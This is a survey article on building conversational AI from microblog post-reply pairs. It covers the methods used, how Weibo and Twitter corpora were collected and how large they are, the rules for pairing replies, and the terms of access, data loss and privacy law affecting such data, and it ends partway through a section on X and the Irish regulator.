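# Training Conversational AI on Microblog Post-Reply Pairs: Sources, Scale, Data Quality and Safety

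## Post-reply pairs and how a chatbot learns from them

A post-reply pair is a short public message and one reply to it. Since about 2010, researchers have gathered millions of these pairs from microblogs, services where people publish short messages that others can answer. They use the pairs to train chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Most of the pairs come from Weibo in China and from Twitter, called X since July 2023. Both services capped messages at 140 characters when researchers built the first collections, so the messages in them are about as long as a remark in conversation.

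*A Dataset for Research on Short-Text Conversation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from Weibo. On their first day in Hawaii, a user posts about watching the sunset from a balcony with a big glass of wine, and seven people reply. One wants to see photos, one asks "How long are you going to stay there?", and one tells the user to stop showing off because some people are still coding in the lab. Another is stuck at an airport because the flight to Honolulu is late. In a training corpus, this exchange becomes seven pairs, each joining the same post to a different reply. All seven replies are appropriate, though they have little in common. One of them, "When will be your talk?", makes sense only to readers who know that the user is in Hawaii for a conference. Wang and colleagues argue that enough pairs make sense on their own for a program to learn from them.

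Builders of earlier dialogue systems wrote rules by hand, or used learning methods that needed little data but a lot of manual design. Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, named the lack of large volumes of real conversation as a major reason for the field's slow progress. Some groups had given their systems question-answer pairs, but even when they generated these automatically, they got only a few thousand. Microblog users write both halves of a pair unprompted, and the service records which reply belongs to which post, whereas in a busy chat room researchers must first work out who is answering whom. Each public reply therefore looked like a free example of how a person responds to a given post.

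### The short-text conversation task

Researchers used these pairs to define a task called short-text conversation (STC), a single exchange in which a person writes one short message and the computer returns one short response. Wang and colleagues simplified the task in two ways. The system ignores all conversation history, and the response only has to be natural, relevant and human-like, with no particular opinion, content or style required. They acknowledged that one round is probably not enough for real conversation, but expected it to help with automatic replies on phones and with voice assistants, and eventually with modelling longer dialogues.

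A post can have many suitable replies, so people have to judge the chatbot's output instead of checking it against a single correct answer. Wang and colleagues' labellers accepted a reply if they could not tell whether it was one of the post's original replies. A remark about the food in England fails under a post about English footballers because it is off topic, and so does a question about when a phone will reach the Chinese market under a post announcing that the phone sells well there, because the post already implies the answer. The labellers also considered whether a reply was the right kind of response. For example, answering a question or passing it on is suitable, but a flat contradiction is not.

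The task soon became a competition. *NTCIR-12 Short Text Conversation (STC) Task* (Shang, Sakai and colleagues) describes a round in which sixteen teams submitted systems that had to answer a new Weibo post with a comment from a fixed collection. *Overview of the NTCIR-13 Short Text Conversation Task* (Shang, Sakai and colleagues, 2017) summarises the next round, which went beyond reusing stored comments.

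### Retrieving a stored reply

The simplest way to use the pairs is to keep them all and search them. Given a new post *x*, a retrieval system scores each candidate reply *y* and returns the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(x,y)$$

Each $\Phi_i$ measures how well the reply matches the post, and each $w_i$ is the weight of that measure. Some measures count the words that the post and reply share. Others score a reply higher if the post it originally answered is similar to the new one. Wang and colleagues also trained a measure that links different words with related meanings, so that "Italy" in a post matches "Sicily" in a reply. Scoring every stored reply in full would take too long, so their system first picks a small set of candidates with quick measures and then ranks that set with fifteen features. They fitted the weights on 422 posts, each with about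 thirty candidate replies that people had labelled as suitable or unsuitable.

The top-ranked reply was suitable for 57% of the posts. When the system replied only to the half of the posts where its best score was highest, the figure rose to 76%. With further matching measures, Ji and colleagues reached 64% with the system replying to every post.

Such a system returns replies written by people, so the grammar is usually sound, but each reply was written for a different post and may not fit the new one. When a post announced Professor Wang's course, the system built by Wang and colleagues returned a reply expressing a wish to attend Professor Li's. When a post advertised for summer interns, the system returned a reply that asked whether the poster was looking for a summer intern. Both replies share many words with the posts, so word matching cannot detect what is wrong with them.

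### "Translating" a post into a reply

In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, published two years before the Weibo dataset, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) tried to generate new replies using statistical machine translation. This method learns which phrases correspond by comparing matched sentences in two languages. They treated posts as the source language and replies as the target language, and trained on the first two messages of about 1.3 million Twitter conversations.

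The idea relies on parallels between a post and its reply. One Twitter user wrote of making a soup that "smells gorgeous", and another replied that it surely "looks delicious too". "Smells" corresponds to "looks", and "gorgeous" to "delicious", much as a French word corresponds to an English one. The translation system gives a high score to replies that read like a normal tweet and whose phrases often appear in response to the phrases in the post.

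Standard translation software failed at this because it repeated the post instead of replying to it. Post and reply are in the same language, and the strongest association in the data is between a word and itself. The software answered the soup post with a slightly altered version of the same sentence, "and you smell gorgeous!" Ritter and colleagues therefore removed phrase pairs in which one phrase contains the other, and penalised replies for sharing words with the post.

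The other difficulty was that most of a reply corresponds to nothing in the post. Standard tools could link an average of 1.7 words per Twitter pair with high confidence, compared with 14 per pair in a set of French and English news sentences. Ritter and colleagues instead considered every possible pairing of phrases up to four words long and used Fisher's exact test to keep those whose phrases occur together far more often than chance would predict. The strongest pairings include "wish me luck" with "good luck", and "my birthday" with "happy birthday".

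They then compared translation with retrieval. For each comparison, they drew 200 tweets and showed paid online workers two replies to each. Three workers chose the better reply for each tweet, and the majority decided.

| Translation system compared with | Share of tweets on which the majority chose translation |
|---|---|
| Stored reply whose original post is most similar to the new post | 64.5% |
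| Stored reply that is itself most similar to the new post | 59.3% |
| Random reply that occurs at least twice in the data | 88.0% |
| Reply that a person actually gave | 14.5% |

The result surprised Ritter and colleagues, who had expected the workers to mark the translation system down for its broken grammar. The workers seem to have cared more about whether a reply fitted the post. But they often disagreed, as one would expect when both replies are poor. The comparison with human replies was also less natural than the others, because the researchers had removed human replies that were off topic.

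Shang, Lu and Li (2015) later found the opposite in *Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation*, which tested both methods on Weibo. Their judges rated 74.4% of the translated replies unsuitable, against 31.5% of the retrieved ones. But the two studies tested different systems. Ritter and colleagues compared a translation system adapted to conversation with an ordinary text search. Shang and colleagues compared translation software on its default settings, the same configuration that had repeated the soup post, with a trained ranking system that used fourteen features. So neither study shows which method is better at its best. Shang and colleagues do have a strong objection in principle to using translation, since a reply doesn't keep the meaning of the post as a translation would. For example, a phrase table could not derive both the request for photos and the complaint about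 the airport from the post about the sunset in Hawaii.

### Generating a reply word by word

Neural networks offered a way to compose new replies without matching phrases. In the network of Shang and colleagues, an encoder converts the post into lists of numbers that represent its content. A decoder then produces the reply one word at a time, using the encoded post and the words it has already produced. Both are recurrent networks, which process text in order and carry a running summary from each word to the next.

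In the same year, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, trained recurrent networks on Twitter exchanges that included one message before the post. They tested the networks by using them to re-rank replies from a translation system and a retrieval system. A network that can assign a probability to any reply can be used either to generate replies or to rank existing ones.

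This approach suited casual chat in particular. The 2018 survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* gives two reasons: such chat seldom requires a program to consult a database or operate anything outside the conversation, and the method scales easily to large, loosely organised collections of text on any topic.

What the network learns is a probability for the whole reply, built up from one probability per word:

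$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Here $x$ is the post and $y$ is the reply. The reply has $T$ words, counting a marker that ends it, and $y_t$ is the word in position $t$. The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of the next word given the post and all the reply's earlier words. The sign $\prod$ means the factors are multiplied. For example, with invented numbers, if the network gives "Lucky" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of a reply to the Hawaii post, "you" 0.6 after it, and the end marker 0.5 after that, the reply "Lucky you" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.006.

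Likelihood training adjusts the network so that the replies in the corpus become as probable as possible. In practice the software minimises a sum of logarithms:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

$D$ is the set of training pairs, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Logarithms turn a product of many tiny probabilities into a sum that a computer can handle, and the minus sign makes a smaller $L$ better. During training, the network always receives the preceding words of the human reply. In use there is no human reply, so the program feeds back the last word the network produced.

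The seven Hawaii pairs share one $x$ but have seven different $y$, so under this objective the network does best on them by dividing its probability among all seven replies. A reply counts in the formula because somebody posted it, and true or kind replies get no more weight than false or rude ones. Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a similar network on helpdesk chats and film subtitles. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, they called this objective the wrong one for conversation. They pointed out that people talk to exchange information and to achieve something over several turns, which predicting the next step does not capture.

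### Pre-training, fine-tuning and decoding

Developers can train a network on other text before training it on post-reply pairs. In pre-training, they train it on a very large body of text, usually by the same next-word prediction; in fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set chosen for a particular behaviour. They can also add a second round of broad training between the two, known as continual pre-training. In *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2020) used all three stages, training first on Chinese novels, then on cleaned Weibo conversations, then on STC pairs. They measured the results by perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely words. Adding the Weibo stage lowered perplexity on STC pairs from 21.3 to 18.4.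 The gain depended on the network's design, since a slightly different variant scored 22.8 after the same three stages.

Decoding turns a trained network's probabilities into a reply, and the same network can give quite different replies under different decoding methods. The program can take the most probable word each time (greedy decoding), or extend several promising partial replies and choose among them at the end (beam search). It can also draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities, with low values favouring the more probable words and high values giving less probable ones a greater chance. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, drew twenty complete replies this way and kept the most probable.

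Researchers still use the word-by-word formula, but with newer networks. The Transformer, which relates all the words of a text to one another directly, came after the phrase tables of 2011 and the recurrent networks of 2015. *DialoGPT* (2019) adapted GPT-2, a Transformer already trained on web text, to conversations from Reddit. Adiwardana and colleagues' chatbot, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters and learned from social media threads, using up to seven earlier messages instead of a single post. For *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues pre-trained a model of up to 137 billion parameters on public dialogue and other web documents, rather than on dialogue alone. They then fine-tuned it on conversations that paid workers had rated for quality and safety. Today's language models broadly follow the same order, learning from general text first and conversational behaviour later,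 and microblog posts are now one of many sources of training data.

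## Collecting pairs from Weibo and Twitter, and how large the corpora are

To build a corpus, researchers choose whose posts to collect, find the replies, and decide which messages to combine into each training example. The last decision can change the number of examples several times over, even when the text stays the same. It also determines whether a chatbot learns only to reply to new posts or also to continue existing conversations.

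On Weibo, a reply is usually a comment listed under the post, so researchers have tended to pick a set of accounts and collect the comments on their posts. A reply on Twitter is itself a tweet that links to the tweet it answers, so researchers could gather a large body of tweets first and connect the replies afterwards.

### From ten researchers to millions of Weibo pairs

Wang, Lu and colleagues began their 2013 crawl with ten researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Each posted on Weibo at least twice a day on average and had at least 100 followers. The team built a list of 3,200 users from the accounts these ten followed. Most were professors, researchers and students in the same field or in machine learning. The team then collected these users' posts from 5 April to 5 June 2013, along with the comments under them, which could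 come from anyone on Weibo.

Wang, Lu and colleagues chose this group to keep the topics fairly narrow. Most of the posts concern research, the arts and sciences, technology companies and jobs, or everyday matters such as food and travel. The post about the sunset in Hawaii, written on a conference trip, fits these topics. After cleaning, the corpus had 628,833 pairs from 46,345 posts, or about fourteen replies per post.

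The same dataset includes about 1.5 million replies for retrieval systems to search. Some have no matching post because the team filtered it out. The dataset also includes the 12,427 labelled pairs used to build the team's retrieval system. Each pair matches a post with a reply that someone wrote under a different post, so the pairs record judgements rather than real exchanges.

Shang and colleagues worked on a much larger scale two years later. They crawled hundreds of millions of pairs, cleaned them in a similar way and kept 4,435,959. They do not describe how they chose the accounts. Later papers call this corpus STC, after the task. It has only 219,905 posts, with about twenty replies to each. The posts contain 125,237 different words, and the replies contain 679,958.

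One reason to collect so many pairs is that any particular kind of exchange is rare. *Assigning personality/identity to a chatting machine for coherent conversation generation* (2017) describes a collection of 9,697,651 Weibo pairs. The researchers wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about its own name, age, city and similar facts, so they searched the collection with about 200 text patterns and found 76,930 candidate pairs. Thirteen people checked these and found that the post asked for such a fact in 42,193 of them, fewer than one in 200 of all the pairs collected.

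The largest Weibo collection made up only of pairs is part of *Pchatbot* (2020) and has 139.0 million of them, according to *EVA* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2021). Each record contains the post, the reply, an ID number for each writer, and the time of each message. In one record, a user posts about how exciting the hail is, and another replies that it's more exciting to go outside. Researchers can use the ID numbers to gather one user's replies and train a chatbot to write like that user.

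### Following a whole tree of comments

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits*, collected posts, direct replies and the messages that followed them for a corpus called PersonalDialog. They started with people who commented on media organisations' Weibo news accounts, partly to avoid spammers. They filtered these commenters by how many followers and posts they had and how many accounts they followed, which left about 300,000 seed users. They then collected the seed users' posts, the comments under those posts, and each commenter's public profile.

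Weibo users can comment on other people's comments, so a post and the comments below it form a reply tree. The post is the root, and each comment without a reply is a leaf. Zheng and colleagues treated each path from the root to a leaf as one conversation, which they call a session.

Zheng and colleagues collected about 60 million sessions from 12 million speakers and kept 20.83 million sessions from 8.47 million speakers. The sessions they kept average 2.7 messages, and only about one in six has four or more. For their own experiments, they used 10 million single exchanges.

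Wang, Ke and colleagues used the same two stages for LCCC, the cleaned Weibo corpus on which they trained their 2020 models. They began with people who comment on news, collected those people's posts and comments, and rebuilt the trees. They then listed the paths using depth-first search, which follows one branch to its leaf and records the path, then goes back to the last fork and takes the next branch, until it has visited every leaf.

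Before cleaning, the corpus had 79 million sessions. About two thirds, or 52.7 million, had just a post and one reply, and the other 26.7 million were longer. Cleaning reduced the total to 6.8 million sessions, about half of which have more than two messages, up from a third.

### Twitter streams and reply chains

Researchers had started collecting Twitter conversations earlier. Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2010), in *Unsupervised Modeling of Twitter Conversations*, used 1.3 million of them to sort tweets into kinds of conversational move without human labels. They pointed out that so much conversation was available only because Twitter "blurs the line between chatting and publishing". For their translation system a year later, they kept only the first post-reply pair of each conversation.

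Sordoni and colleagues had access to the Firehose, Twitter's feed of all public tweets. From June to August 2012, they extracted 127 million triples of consecutive messages, which they call the context, the message and the response. They took only triples in which the same user wrote the first and third messages, so each one shows two people taking turns. They then kept the 29 million triples that contained at least one common two-word phrase, and trained their networks on 4 million of those.

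They also paid people to rate about 33,000 candidate triples on a five-point scale, with three raters for each. They used the 4,232 triples that averaged 4 or more for tuning and testing. The candidates may not be typical of the whole collection, so these figures can't be used to estimate the share of good exchanges on Twitter.

For *Neural Response Generation with Meta-Words*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) took 10 million single-exchange pairs from the Twitter Firehose for June and July 2016 and kept 4,759,823. They prepared a set of Reddit pairs in the same way and reported its results separately.

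The largest Twitter collection comes from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. Sugiyama, Mizukami and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Empirical Analysis of Training Strategies of Transformer-based Japanese Chit-chat Systems*. They took a random sample of Japanese users and retrieved all their tweets from January 2016 to March 2018. They cleaned the tweets before linking replies into conversations, so no conversation contains a tweet that failed the cleaning.

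They then followed each chain of replies from its first tweet, using each later tweet as a reply for the model to learn and all the tweets before it as the context. A chain A-B-C-D gives three examples: A with the reply B, AB with the reply C, and ABC with the reply D. The rule excludes B with the reply C because it omits the start of the conversation. This produced 2.1 billion examples, totaling 521 GB.

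In *User-Specific Dialogue Generation*, another NTT team (Otsuka, Matsuo and colleagues, 2024) reused the method to build 1.3 billion examples from newer tweets, posted by a million users in 2020 and 2021. They added a profile of each user to the examples, with details such as age, gender, occupation and region. Twitter does not supply these details uniformly, so the team used software to infer them from a year of each user's posts.

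### Collections that mix in other sources

Some of the best-known corpora are only partly microblog data. Wang, Ke and colleagues released LCCC in two versions. LCCC-base comes entirely from Weibo. For LCCC-large, they added about 12 million raw conversations from other sources, including the discussion sites Tieba, Douban and PTT, film subtitles, and customer-service chats from online shops. They also filtered this version less strictly. LCCC-large has 12.0 million conversations, 5.2 million more than LCCC-base. Some of the extra conversations come from Weibo, because the looser filter let more of them through.

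Zhou and colleagues built WDC-Dialogue, the training data for their chatbot EVA, from three kinds of exchange on several Chinese platforms. The first is the repost, in which a user shares someone else's post and adds a remark. Other users can share that version with remarks of their own, so reposts form a reply tree from which a depth-first search can extract conversations. The second is the ordinary comment. Some forums' web pages do not show which comment answers which, so these trees are shallower and the conversations shorter. The third comes from question-and-answer sites, where they paired each question with each of its answers to form separate exchanges.

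WDC-Dialogue has 1.4 billion sessions and 3.0 billion messages. The average session has 2.1 messages, although reposts can produce long conversations. If every session has at least two messages, at most about 15% have three or more, and the rest are single exchanges.

*EVA2.0* (Gu, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor model's corpus, which combines a heavily filtered WDC-Dialogue with film and television subtitles, dialogue from novels, data from a question-and-answer site, the whole of LCCC, and conversations written by paid workers. The corpus has 0.4 billion sessions. Gu and colleagues name Weibo and Douban as examples of their social media sources but do not give the share from each.

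The second part of *Pchatbot* contains about 59 million pairs from five Chinese legal-advice sites, where lawyers answer questions from the public. These exchanges date from October 2003 to February 2017. A model trained on both parts would learn from legal consultations as well as from chat. Because the second part contains no microblog data, the total size of *Pchatbot* overstates how much Weibo data it has.

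The training data for Google's Meena is harder to classify. Adiwardana and colleagues describe it as public-domain social media conversations and name no platform. Gu and colleagues refer to it as Reddit data, while Sugiyama and colleagues say only that it came from social networking services. Google's researchers treated each message in a conversation tree as a reply to the messages above it, which gave 867 million examples, or 341 GB of text. Since nobody outside Google can tell how much of this came from Twitter, Meena's results are weak evidence about microblog data in particular.

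### One reply tree under different rules

An invented example shows how much the pairing rule matters. Aya posts that she has moved to Osaka and asks where to eat ramen (message A). Ben recommends a place by the station (B). Aya asks him which exit to take (C), and he tells her (D). Emi replies to the original post to welcome Aya (E), and Fumi replies to Ben's recommendation to say that the place is good (F). The six messages form a tree with three leaves, D, E and F.

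In the table below, an arrow separates the context from the reply that the model has to learn.

| Rule | What the tree yields | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the original post only (Wang, Lu and colleagues) | A→B, A→E | 2 pairs |
| All earlier messages as context (Sugiyama and colleagues) | A→B, AB→C, ABC→D, AB→F, A→E | 5 pairs |
| Three messages, with the same person writing the first and third (Sordoni and colleagues) | AB→C, BC→D | 2 triples |
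| Every path from root to leaf (Wang, Ke and colleagues) | ABCD, ABF, AE | 3 sessions |

Under the first rule, every context is a post that opens a conversation. The model learns from Ben's recommendation and Emi's welcome, but not from Aya's question about the exit or Ben's answer to it. NTT's rule keeps both and uses every message except the original post as a reply exactly once, so a tree of *N* messages gives *N* − 1 examples, however it branches. With triples, the model learns from Aya's question and Ben's answer, but never from a first reply to a post. The triples exclude Fumi's remark because three different people wrote A, B and F.

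The difference grows with the length of the conversation. A single chain of ten messages contains one direct reply to the original post, so it gives one pair under the first rule and nine under NTT's. NTT's rule also copies a lot of text, because each example repeats the whole conversation up to that point. A chain of *n* messages takes up

$$2+3+\dots+n=\frac{(n-1)(n+2)}{2}$$

messages' worth of space. For the chain A-B-C-D this is 9, and for a chain of ten it is 54.

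Teams have turned sessions into training examples in different ways. Wang, Ke and colleagues treated each message after the first as a reply to the messages before it. The three sessions in the example then give six training examples, including A→B twice, because Ben's recommendation lies on two paths. If fifty people had answered Ben separately, A→B would appear fifty times. Removing duplicate sessions would not prevent this, because the sessions differ in their later messages. This method can therefore unintentionally give extra weight in training to early replies that attract many answers.

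Zhou and colleagues trained EVA to produce only the last message of each session. The same three sessions then give three examples, ABC→D, AB→F and A→E, so the model never learns to produce Ben's recommendation or Aya's question.

A path can also include messages from several people. A session made of A, B and F looks like a conversation between two people if the corpus does not record who wrote each message, and Gu and colleagues note that most public social media corpora do not. They tried labeling the messages as if two speakers took turns, but this made their model worse. Its word overlap with human replies, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 16.6 to 14.4 in longer conversations and from 16.2 to 13.3 in single exchanges. They attribute the drop to noise that the false assumption added to the training data. That is plausible, but they did not test the same model with the true identities,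 so the labels themselves might be part of the problem.

The rules for popular posts also differ. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept the first 100 comments on a post, because later ones often answer other comments instead of the post. Shang and colleagues kept the first 30 for a similar reason. Xu and colleagues removed every message with more than 20 replies to keep popular messages from dominating training. Gu and colleagues set a limit of 1,000. Before any other filtering, a post with 500 direct replies would therefore contribute 100 pairs under Wang and Lu's rule, 30 under Shang's, none under Xu's and all 500 under Gu's.

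### The corpora compared

The table lists the main collections. "Collected" is the size before cleaning, if reported, and "kept" is the size after cleaning. "By 2015" means the posts date from 2015 or earlier, judging by the paper's publication year. An asterisk marks collections that include other sources or whose platform is unknown.

| Corpus | Platform | Language | Date of posts | Unit | Collected | Kept |
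|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritter and colleagues | Twitter | English | by 2010 | conversation | – | 1.3 million |
| Sordoni and colleagues | Twitter | English | June–Aug 2012 | triple | 127 million | 29 million |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | Weibo | Chinese | Apr–June 2013 | pair | – | 0.63 million |
| STC, Shang and colleagues | Weibo | Chinese | by 2015 | pair | hundreds of millions | 4.4 million |
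| *Assigning personality/identity to a chatting machine for coherent conversation generation* | Weibo | Chinese | by 2017 | pair | – | 9.7 million |
| Xu and colleagues, Twitter set | Twitter | English | June–July 2016 | pair | 10 million | 4.8 million |
| PersonalDialog, Zheng and colleagues | Weibo | Chinese | by 2019 | session | about 60 million | 20.8 million |
| LCCC-base, Wang, Ke and colleagues | Weibo | Chinese | by 2020 | session | 79 million | 6.8 million |
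| LCCC-large, Wang, Ke and colleagues | Weibo and others* | Chinese | by 2020 | session | 91 million | 12.0 million |
| *Pchatbot*, Weibo part | Weibo | Chinese | by 2020 | pair | – | 139.0 million |
| Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues | not named* | English | by 2020 | context and reply | – | 867 million (341 GB) |
| NTT, Sugiyama and colleagues | Twitter | Japanese | Jan 2016–Mar 2018 | context and reply | – | 2.1 billion (521 GB) |
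| WDC-Dialogue, Zhou and colleagues | several Chinese platforms* | Chinese | by 2021 | session | – | 1.4 billion (181 GB) |
| EVA2.0, Gu and colleagues | WDC-Dialogue and others* | Chinese | by 2022 | session | – | 0.4 billion (60 GB) |
| NTT, Otsuka and colleagues | Twitter | Japanese | 2020–2021 | context and reply | – | 1.3 billion |

Other researchers cannot always get the full corpus that a team kept. Wang, Ke and colleagues published both versions of LCCC, while Zheng and colleagues ask anyone who wants PersonalDialog to contact them. Sordoni and colleagues offered only the tweet identifiers of their 4,232 highly rated triples, out of the 29 million.

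The fairest measure of growth compares corpora that count the same thing on the same platform. Collections of single Weibo exchanges grew from 0.63 million pairs in 2013 to 4.4 million in 2015, 9.7 million in 2017 and 139 million in 2020, an increase of about 220 times in seven years. NTT's corpus of 2.1 billion examples is more than 3,000 times the size of the 2013 corpus, but part of that difference comes from its different pairing rule.

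Every message in a session except the first is a reply, so subtracting the number of sessions from the number of messages gives the number of replies, which is closer to a count of pairs. LCCC-base has 20.1 million messages in 6.8 million sessions, so it has 13.3 million replies, and PersonalDialog has 35.4 million. These figures are upper limits on the number of different replies, because a message that lies on several paths counts once for each path.

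Counts of messages can mislead for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues list STC as having 8.9 million messages, twice its number of pairs, which counts each post again for every reply to it. STC has 219,905 posts and 4.3 million different replies, or about 4.5 million separate texts.

File sizes also depend on the pairing rule. An average example in NTT's 2021 corpus has 62.3 characters of context and 20.3 of reply. At three bytes per character, which is usual for Japanese, 2.1 billion examples take up about 520 GB, almost exactly the size that Sugiyama and colleagues report. About three quarters of that is context, much of it tweets that also appear as replies in other examples. The replies alone would take up about 128 GB. So although the file is nearly three times the size of WDC-Dialogue, it does not contain three times as much conversation.

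Adding up the rows would count some conversations more than once. EVA2.0's data contains LCCC and a filtered version of WDC-Dialogue. PersonalDialog and LCCC both start from people who comment on Weibo news, and two researchers worked on both, so the crawls may well overlap. Other papers train on part of an existing corpus. *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data* (2019), for example, uses 14.4 million messages sampled from PersonalDialog.

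## Who may collect and train on the posts

Outside researchers could build large Twitter corpora because the company let them download tweets in bulk. X, formerly Twitter, now charges for that access, and since June 2025 its developer agreement has banned training large AI models on downloaded posts. X still trains its own chatbot, Grok, on users' public posts. In the European Union those posts count as personal data, and the Irish regulator has been looking into X's use of them since 2024. Weibo corpora are subject to different terms and to Chinese law.

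### How access to Twitter closed

Most researchers could download only modest numbers of tweets through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data. A few organisations had access to the Firehose, the full stream of public tweets. It supplied the data for Sordoni and colleagues and for Xu and colleagues.

In January 2021, Twitter began offering academic researchers free access to its whole public archive, up to 10 million tweets a month. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced the end of free access, and the academic programme closed later that year. The new Basic plan cost $100 a month and let a developer read 10,000 tweets a month, while the Pro plan cost $5,000 a month and raised the limit to a million.

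Xu and colleagues started from 10 million pairs, or up to 20 million tweets. Collecting that many would have taken two months and cost nothing under the academic programme. At the 2023 prices, it would have taken twenty months and cost $100,000 on the Pro plan, or taken more than 160 years on the Basic plan. X has changed its prices since then, and its largest customers negotiate their own contracts, but university groups can no longer collect conversations from Twitter for free.

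### What X forbids to others and allows itself

Paying for posts does not give developers the right to train on them. The 17 October 2025 version of X's developer agreement forbids developers from using X's API or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model" (X, 2025). Vidonne (2025), in *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*, dates the clause to 4 June 2025.

A foundation model is usually a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The agreement's list of definitions includes neither term, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a small network trained only on post-reply pairs, like the one Shang and colleagues built in 2015. The developers of such a network would still need X's permission, because the licence covers analysis of posts only "as explicitly approved by X". The clause does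 rule out fine-tuning an existing large language model on post-reply pairs, however few.

X's agreement with developers still covers posts after they have been cleaned or rearranged, because X defines its content to include posts, post IDs, user profiles, and any copies or derivative works. Developers may not pass this material to third parties unless the agreement expressly allows it.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, gives European researchers one other way to get data from the largest services. X limits this access to non-commercial research on systemic risks in the EU, so a study of how abusive replies spread might qualify, but building a chatbot would not. Researchers may share the data only with the people named in their application, regulators and others the law allows, so they could not publish their corpus for others to check.

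X has kept much wider rights for itself. Under its terms of service since November 2024, every user grants X a licence that covers training AI models. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) describes help pages on which X tells users that it may share their public posts and Grok conversations with xAI for training and fine-tuning. This sharing is on by default for accounts in the United States. xAI, which develops Grok, bought X in March 2025.

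The developer ban therefore does little to keep anyone's posts out of AI training. Vidonne suggests that X wanted to protect the competitive value of its posts, and perhaps to sell access to chosen partners. X's terms fit that explanation better than a concern for privacy, which would presumably have led X to limit its own use as well.

American users also have few binding protections. One is an order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2022, after Twitter targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that users had given for account security. According to Tech Times, X has asked the FTC to lift the order at the end of 2026, arguing, among other things, that doing so is critical to American leadership in AI. The FTC took public comments on the request until July 2026.

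### Corpora that shrink or disappear

Even when access was free, Twitter's terms made research hard to repeat. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* explains that neither researchers nor language resource organisations could redistribute most social media data. Researchers could publish tweet IDs, as Sordoni and colleagues did, so that others could download the text themselves. But Twitter withheld tweets that users had deleted or that came from suspended accounts, and required anyone with copies to delete them.

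These lists shrink with time. The survey mentions a Twitter dataset from 2013 that had lost about 25% of its tweets by 2015. The figure comes from a personal communication about a single dataset, so it is only a rough guide. The loss of usable conversation would be larger, because a pair is no use once either half has gone. If each tweet had a 75% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the share of surviving pairs would be

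$$0.75\times 0.75\approx 0.56$$

and the share of surviving three-message exchanges would be about 0.42. Tweets do not really vanish independently. In the triples that Sordoni and colleagues collected, the same person wrote the first and third messages, so a single suspension removes both. More triples would then survive than this estimate suggests, but still fewer than 75%.

The missing tweets are also unlikely to be a random sample. Suspended accounts probably include many spammers and abusive users, so a team that downloads the tweets on an old list today would get a corpus with less spam and abuse than the original team's. If its chatbot were then more polite, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from a better method and how much from the missing tweets.

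Dialogue researchers responded by building their own datasets and running competing systems on them. This makes comparisons within each paper fair, but scores from different papers are hard to compare. The survey reports no known established public dataset from Twitter or Reddit for training and testing such systems as of 2018. Rerunning an experiment on Firehose data from 2012 requires the original team's files, because collecting new data would make it a different experiment.

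Weibo researchers more often released the text itself, which avoids gradual loss but leaves the corpus dependent on whoever hosts the file. The 4.4 million STC pairs are one of the most widely used corpora in the field. The GitHub page *The Data set of Neural Responding Machine for Short-Text Conversation* (AndrewShang, 2016) offered them for research. One user commented that the link no longer worked, another linked to a copy, and a third then reported that all the links were dead. The page now links to a copy on Baidu's file-sharing service.

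Such copies also preserve comments that their writers may have deleted from Weibo. To prevent this, X's current agreement requires developers to make all reasonable efforts to remove a deleted post as soon as possible, and in any case within 24 hours of a written request from X or the user. Removing a pair's influence from a trained network is much harder than deleting the pair from a file, and the surest method is to train the network again without that pair.

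### Why a public reply is still personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exception for information that people publish. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, defines personal data as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable, including people who can be recognised from an online identifier such as a username. A company that trains on public replies therefore needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the users' interests do not override, and must tell people what it is doing.

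Deleting usernames from a corpus may not be enough to hide who wrote the posts, because anyone can search for the exact words of a reply that is still online. A single pair can also reveal something about two people. In the Hawaii example, one reply reveals that its writer is stuck at an airport. Another asks when the user will give a talk, which reveals why the user travelled. The user could delete the original post but could not control what other people revealed in their replies.

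Some corpora add to the risk by linking replies to their writers. *Pchatbot* does this with user IDs, and Otsuka and colleagues do it with inferred profiles. The GDPR may well not apply to these Chinese and Japanese collections, but they show how much someone can learn about a person by gathering their scattered replies.

### X, Grok and the Irish regulator

X's European company is in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is its lead regulator for the whole EU. The first dispute concerned public posts that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 to train Grok. According to CPO Magazine, users could not opt out until 16 July, more than two months after X started collecting the data.

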